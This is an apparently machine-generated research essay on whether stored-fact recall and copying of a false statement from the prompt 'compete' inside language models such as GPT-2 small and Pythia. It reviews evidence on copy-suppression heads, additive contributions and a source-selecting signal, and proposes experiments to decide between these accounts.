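Copying passes this test easily. GPT-2 small repeats the false word in nearly all the original "Redefine" prompts, including many where it would not have given the fact anyway. Recall passes when the prompt contains no falsehood. It's less clear whether recall still works when the prompt contains a falsehood but the model is prevented from copying it.

The question-format prompts are the best available test, because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-2 answers truthfully when the prompt contains no false statement. With the two copy-suppressing heads boosted, GPT-2 gave neither the true word nor the false one on about a third of these prompts, but some other word, perhaps "The". Suppressing the copy therefore did not always bring back the true answer, even though the model gives that answer when the falsehood is absent.

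The falsehood may have weakened recall before it reached the last position. Or the boosted heads may have lowered "Apple" along with "Google". L10H7 often suppresses a few related words at once, though in the published examples these are mostly variants of one word. The rescaling before the output can't be the whole reason, because it shrinks the gap between "Apple" and "The" but doesn't reverse their order.

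### Are both at work on the same prompt?

Ortu and colleagues point out that the scores of both words rise at the last position in the late layers. But the score of "Apple" could rise there along with the scores of all other technology companies, without the model using anything it has learned about the iPhone. A better measure would be how far the score of "Apple" rises above those of companies that the prompt doesn't mention, such as "Microsoft".

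The capitals test gives clearer evidence of recall. When a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, Pythia-1.4b still often answers "Warsaw", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Correct answers like this are more common for countries that appear often in its training text. Random guessing could hardly produce that pattern, so recall must be involved in many of these answers.

The best evidence for competition in GPT-2 small is that ablating heads L10H7 and L11H10 removed most of its few factual answers. In those prompts, about 350 of 10,000, the true word had enough support to win when the heads were present, but copying was strong enough to change the answer once they were removed. The support for the true word could have come from recall or from copying part of the subject. For the other 96 per cent of prompts, where the false word wins anyway, there is little evidence that GPT-2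 recalls the fact at all.

In chat assistants, whether recall takes part seems to depend on the prompt. Jeripity Venkata uses the term "competitive integration" only for conversations in which the model's own knowledge has already come up, for instance because it has just answered the question. In these conversations, each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity lowered the odds that the model adopted the false answer by 31 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. When the prompt contained only the false statement, popularity made little difference. On this account, too, competition describes only some conflicts.

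### Does either one inhibit the other?

L10H7 clearly inhibits copying, since it lowers the score of "Google". But recall doesn't seem to trigger this inhibition, because McDougall and colleagues saw the head lower the scores of correct names and random tokens too. The head suppresses the copy in response to copying itself.

To show that recall inhibits copying, researchers would have to find that the head lowers "Google" more when the model has stored more information about the iPhone. Copy suppression predicts no such increase. If anything, strong support for "Apple" should make "Google" a slightly less dominant prediction, so the head should lower it less.

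The evidence is stronger for inhibition in the opposite direction. In the vision-language models that Paraselli and colleagues studied, attention from the subject's name to the false statement weakened what the MLP blocks retrieved about the subject. This loss of recall happens well before the two answers meet at the last position. But it comes from attending to the false statement, which isn't necessarily the same as copying from it.

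Attention could also produce its own competition, because a head's attention weights sum to 1. A head that reads mostly from "Google" can't read much from "iPhone". The jamming that Farahani and colleagues saw in Gemma2-2B, with attention moving from the false word to the subject, doesn't show that the two compete for attention in the same head. They recorded only the largest weight that any head gave to each position, so one head may have reduced its attention to the false word while a different head increased its attention to the subject.

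### Contributions that add up

A simpler description is that the model adds up support for each word, and "Apple" and "Google" compete only because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, makes all words compete. This description draws on work by Chughtai and colleagues, who studied how models recall facts when the prompt doesn't contradict them, mainly in Pythia-2.8b.

One of their prompts is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's output by the position it reads from, which let them separate four sources of support for "Italy":

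- *Subject heads* read from "Colosseum" and raise words that the model associates with it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- *Relation heads* read from "country of" and raise many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", with little regard to the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- MLP blocks at the last position raise many countries without favouring the right one.

They class a head as a subject head if, on average, it draws more than ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if it draws more than ten times as much from the relation. Both kinds also promote wrong answers. For example, some subject heads still promote "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". "Italy" gets the highest score because it is the word that the different contributions all promote.

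Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently raise the right answer's score, they must differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum must favour the right answer even if no single component ranks it first. Their toy example is a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds one point if the number is divisible by 2 and one if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5. The number 6 scores +0.5 and the number 4 scores −0.5, although neither divisibility test could settle the question alone.

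Extending this to a false statement is an inference, since none of their prompts contained one. One could add a term for copying, so that the logit of a word $w$ is

$$\ell(w) = s(w) + r(w) + c(w)$$

where $s$ is the support that depends on the subject, $r$ the support from the relation and $c$ the support from copying, which suppressing heads reduce. The two answers then compare as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Google})}{P(\text{Apple})} = \Delta s + \Delta r + \Delta c$$

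with each $\Delta$ standing for the value for "Google" minus the value for "Apple". Since both are technology companies, $\Delta r$ should be small. If the terms are independent, weakening copying by a fixed amount always changes the ratio by the same factor, however well the model knows the fact.

Some results look like this. Boosting the two heads in GPT-2 small changed the ratio of true to false answers by a similar factor for all six opening words, though that ratio compares numbers of prompts, not probabilities on one prompt. The steady effect of popularity in assistants would also fit, but it is a weak test because Jeripity Venkata used logistic regression, which assumes a constant effect on the log odds.

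Outputs add in every transformer by construction, so the informative part of the claim is that the contributions don't depend on one another. The evidence is against that part. L10H7 contributes less when the name mover heads are removed. Its suppression also falls outside Chughtai and colleagues' definition, which covers only components that raise the right answer. If reading the false statement weakens recall at the subject, $s$ also depends on that statement. Simple addition is a good first approximation to what happens at the last position, but it doesn't explain well how the terms got their values.

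### One copying mechanism, turned up or down

Perhaps recall plays little part in the conflict, and the outcome depends on how strongly the model copies from the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues come close to this view when they summarise the original study as finding that the important heads promote or suppress copying and leave recall largely unchanged. Wiegman and colleagues also propose revising the idea of a competition, and call the fact-favouring heads "copy regulators".

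Much of what researchers know about GPT-2 small fits the description "competition of mechanisms". The heads with the largest margins all read from the false word, and the model copies more when the repeated passage is longer. When boosted heads suppress the false word, the model usually predicts the true word instead if that word appears in the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that even opening words such as "Review" encourage copying to varying degrees.

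But this can't describe Pythia-1.4b in the capitals test. If only the strength of copying mattered, the model could not answer "Warsaw", and the country's frequency in the training text should not affect how often it does. Nor can it describe Pythia-6.9B, which, with its heads unmodified, gives the fact in about 30 per cent of the prompts whose subject doesn't contain it. A defender could say that recall supplies a fixed background score and that copying decides whether this score is enough. That is reasonable, but it is close to the additive description.

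### A signal that selects the source

Farahani and colleagues describe the choice as arbitration. On this view, the model first selects either the prompt or its memory as its source and answers from it. The other source might then be barely active, in which case the two would not compete at the end.

If such a signal exists, changing it should move the model from one answer to the other for many kinds of fact, and should bring back the remembered answer rather than some third word. Their arbitration vector does this fairly well in the two models with 2 billion weights. The one-dimensional knob that Minder and colleagues found is another candidate. The strong effect of telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge also looks like selection, though that model's internal workings aren't available to inspect.

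A direction that controls the answer when researchers alter it may not be what the model normally uses. Farahani and colleagues got their best results with a vector 30 times its natural size. Minder and colleagues first fine-tuned their models to choose between the two sources, which could have created or strengthened the signal.

The other difficulty is that the arbitration vector restores recall only at the position of the false word. If it controlled a general choice between memory and prompt, we might expect it to work at the last token too, where the model is about to answer. Farahani and colleagues reply that the last token is too late, because the model has already accepted the statement by then. But the position also fits a simpler explanation, that the vector marks one word as irrelevant and later heads therefore ignore it. This would be consistent with how they built the vector,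 from relevant and irrelevant sentences. Marking a word as irrelevant would affect whether the model answers from memory or the prompt, without any part of the model representing a choice between them.

### Heads that carry both sources

It may also be wrong to assign each head to either recall or copying, since some may do both, depending on the prompt. L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favours the true word for some kinds of answer and the false word for others, and two of the heads that Li and colleagues studied in Gemma had the opposite effect when the false statement was a paragraph instead of a sentence. The mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b show that one head can make two contributions from two places in the prompt, although both served recall.

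The early studies' methods would tend to miss this. When Yu and colleagues ran their 200 selection prompts in batches of five, every head's role varied somewhat between batches. They kept the heads that pushed consistently in one direction. This is a sensible way to find heads worth changing, but it guarantees that the selected heads appear to have fixed roles. Jeripity Venkata expresses a similar reservation about the memory heads and context heads of the PH3 method, calling the distinction "dominant-function, not exclusive-function".

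The evidence from GPT-2 small supports fixed roles fairly well. Its strongest heads favour the same side for every category of answer that Campregher and colleagues tested, and L10H7's weights lower the attended word's score across most of the vocabulary. The theory of shared heads is also hard to test unless it specifies what in the prompt sets a head's role, because otherwise almost any result is compatible with it.

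Chughtai and colleagues' method of splitting an attention head's output by position could make this description more precise. In the iPhone prompt, researchers could separate the part of a head's output that comes from "Google" from the part that comes from "iPhone", and see whether the second part raises the model's score for "Apple". The published tracing of the conflict mostly reports the head's total output.

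### When the subject gives no hint

In the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the subject doesn't contain the answer. For prompts like this, the descriptions lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers suppress "Google" at the last position, as they do by boosting L10H7 and L11H10.

| Description | What the model should say next |
|---|---|
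| Two mechanisms, each sufficient and both active | "Apple", because only the copy stood in its way |
| Contributions that add up | What it would say without the falsehood: "Apple" if it knows the fact, otherwise probably another company |
| One copying mechanism, little recall | Some third word, since there is no other answer to copy |
| A signal that selects the source | Some third word, because the signal still points to the prompt; "Apple" only if researchers change the signal itself |
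| Heads that carry both sources | "Apple" if the intervention spares what the heads read from "iPhone", otherwise some third word |

With the two heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 small gave a third word on 45 per cent of the 3,771 prompts of this kind and the true word on 23 per cent. At first sight, this seems to count against the idea of two sufficient mechanisms and support the copying account.

Without the boost, though, the model gave the true word in only 412 of all 10,000 prompts. Even if all 412 were among the 3,771 prompts without a hint, they would make up about 11 per cent of that group. With the boost, the model gave the true word in 23 per cent of the group, or about 870 prompts, so suppressing the copy uncovered the fact in at least 450 or so prompts where something had been hiding it. A few of these may be lucky guesses, since "Apple" is a likely developer of almost any electronic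 device, but so many are hard to explain without recall.

The 45 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Campregher and colleagues used the original prompts, and for almost half of these GPT-2 does not give the true word even when nothing contradicts it. Prompts without a hint are probably overrepresented among them. When a model hasn't learned who developed a product, the additive description predicts a third word after suppression.

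Dotsinski and colleagues avoided this problem in their filtered "Redefine" prompts, and only about 3 per cent of those ended in a third word after a fivefold boost. That result is also inconclusive, because the false word still won 52 per cent of the time, so the boost had often failed to remove the copy, and their count doesn't separate subjects with and without a hint. Their question-format prompts are harder to reconcile with simple addition or with two sufficient mechanisms. GPT-2 could answer all of these questions, yet about a third of them still ended in a third word.

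In Pythia-6.9B, boosting raised the share of true answers on prompts without a hint by only about 10 percentage points. This could be because the boost was too weak to suppress the copied word, or because it suppressed that word and other wrong words took its place.

### GPT-2 small and larger models

For GPT-2 small, the evidence favours a mixture of two descriptions. Scores add up at the last position. The largest terms raising the false word's score come from copying, and the largest terms lowering it come from heads that react to copying. Recall contributes on a minority of prompts. Researchers have examined this model's heads in far more detail than any other model's and have found no sign that recall drives the suppression.

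Models with a billion or more weights clearly recall facts while a falsehood is present, so it is safer to claim that recall and copying are active together in these models. Their copying also seems to depend less on exact repetition. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, the false word's final logit fell by about 20 per cent in GPT-2 small but by less than 10 per cent in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They take this as a sign that larger models respond more to what the prompt means. The comparison is rough because a percentage of a logit doesn't mean the same thing in different models.

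It is unclear whether selection takes over as models grow. The arbitration vector was much weaker in OLMo-2-1B than in the two models with 2 billion weights, and Farahani and colleagues suggest it may depend on scale. But OLMo comes from a different family with different training, and one smaller model can't establish a trend. All three models were also instruction-tuned, unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, so a signal for choosing a source could come from learning to follow instructions and have little to do with size.

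Some of the apparent difference between models may come from the methods. Researchers looked for heads in GPT-2 and directions in the newer models, and in each case they found what they looked for. We can't rule out an arbitration signal in GPT-2 small, because no one has looked for one there.

### Experiments that would decide

The easiest test requires no change inside the model. Researchers could take facts the model normally gets right, put the false statement in the prompt, and ignore "Google" when they read the scores for the next word. If "Apple" ranks next, the model was recalling the fact while it copied "Google". If "Microsoft" or "the" ranks next, recall was absent or too weak to matter. This test avoids the side effects of boosting heads by a factor of 5 or 10. Comparing the runner-up with the model's answer to the same sentence without a falsehood would show, for each prompt,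 whether the false statement only adds a candidate or also weakens recall.

A test for inhibition would block the two routes separately and together. To block recall, researchers would stop the last position from reading the subject. To block copying, they would stop every later position from reading the false word. They should do both by setting attention weights to zero after normalisation, so that blocking one link doesn't automatically strengthen another. Let $\ell_{11}$ be the score of "Apple", measured against the average for other companies, with both routes open, $\ell_{01}$ the score with recall blocked, $\ell_{10}$ with copying blocked and $\ell_{00}$ with both blocked. Then

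$$I = (\ell_{11} - \ell_{01}) - (\ell_{10} - \ell_{00})$$

compares what recall adds when the model can read the falsehood with what it adds when the model can't. If contributions simply add, $I$ is about zero. If reading the falsehood inhibits recall, $I$ is negative. The same calculation for the score of "Google", with the two routes exchanged, would show whether recall inhibits copying.

Researchers could test for a selecting signal by first measuring how far each unmodified prompt lies along the arbitration vector and checking whether this predicts the answer better than the two words' scores at the same layer. They could then swap only that value between a prompt that leads to copying and one that leads to recall, to see whether a change of normal size is enough to switch the answer. Running all of these tests on several sizes of Pythia, with facts that each size knows, would separate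 the effect of scale from differences between model families.

### A good name for the problem

"Competition of mechanisms" is a fair name for a situation in which a model's memory and its prompt support different answers and it can give only one. The name also drew attention to a question that studies of recall and of copying had each left out. But it is misleading as a description of what happens inside GPT-2 small. It suggests that the remembered fact suppresses the prompt's answer, when most of the known suppression comes from attention heads that would also suppress an answer copied from a true statement. "Copying held back by copy suppression" is closer to the evidence.

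"Competition of mechanisms" may be the right description for larger models, but the evidence doesn't yet establish it. These models do recall facts while a contradicting statement is present, and in some of them reading that statement seems to weaken recall, which is the closest anyone has found to real inhibition. But many of the same results would appear if the model chose early on whether to use its memory or the prompt, and the outcome might then be settled before there were two answers to compete.
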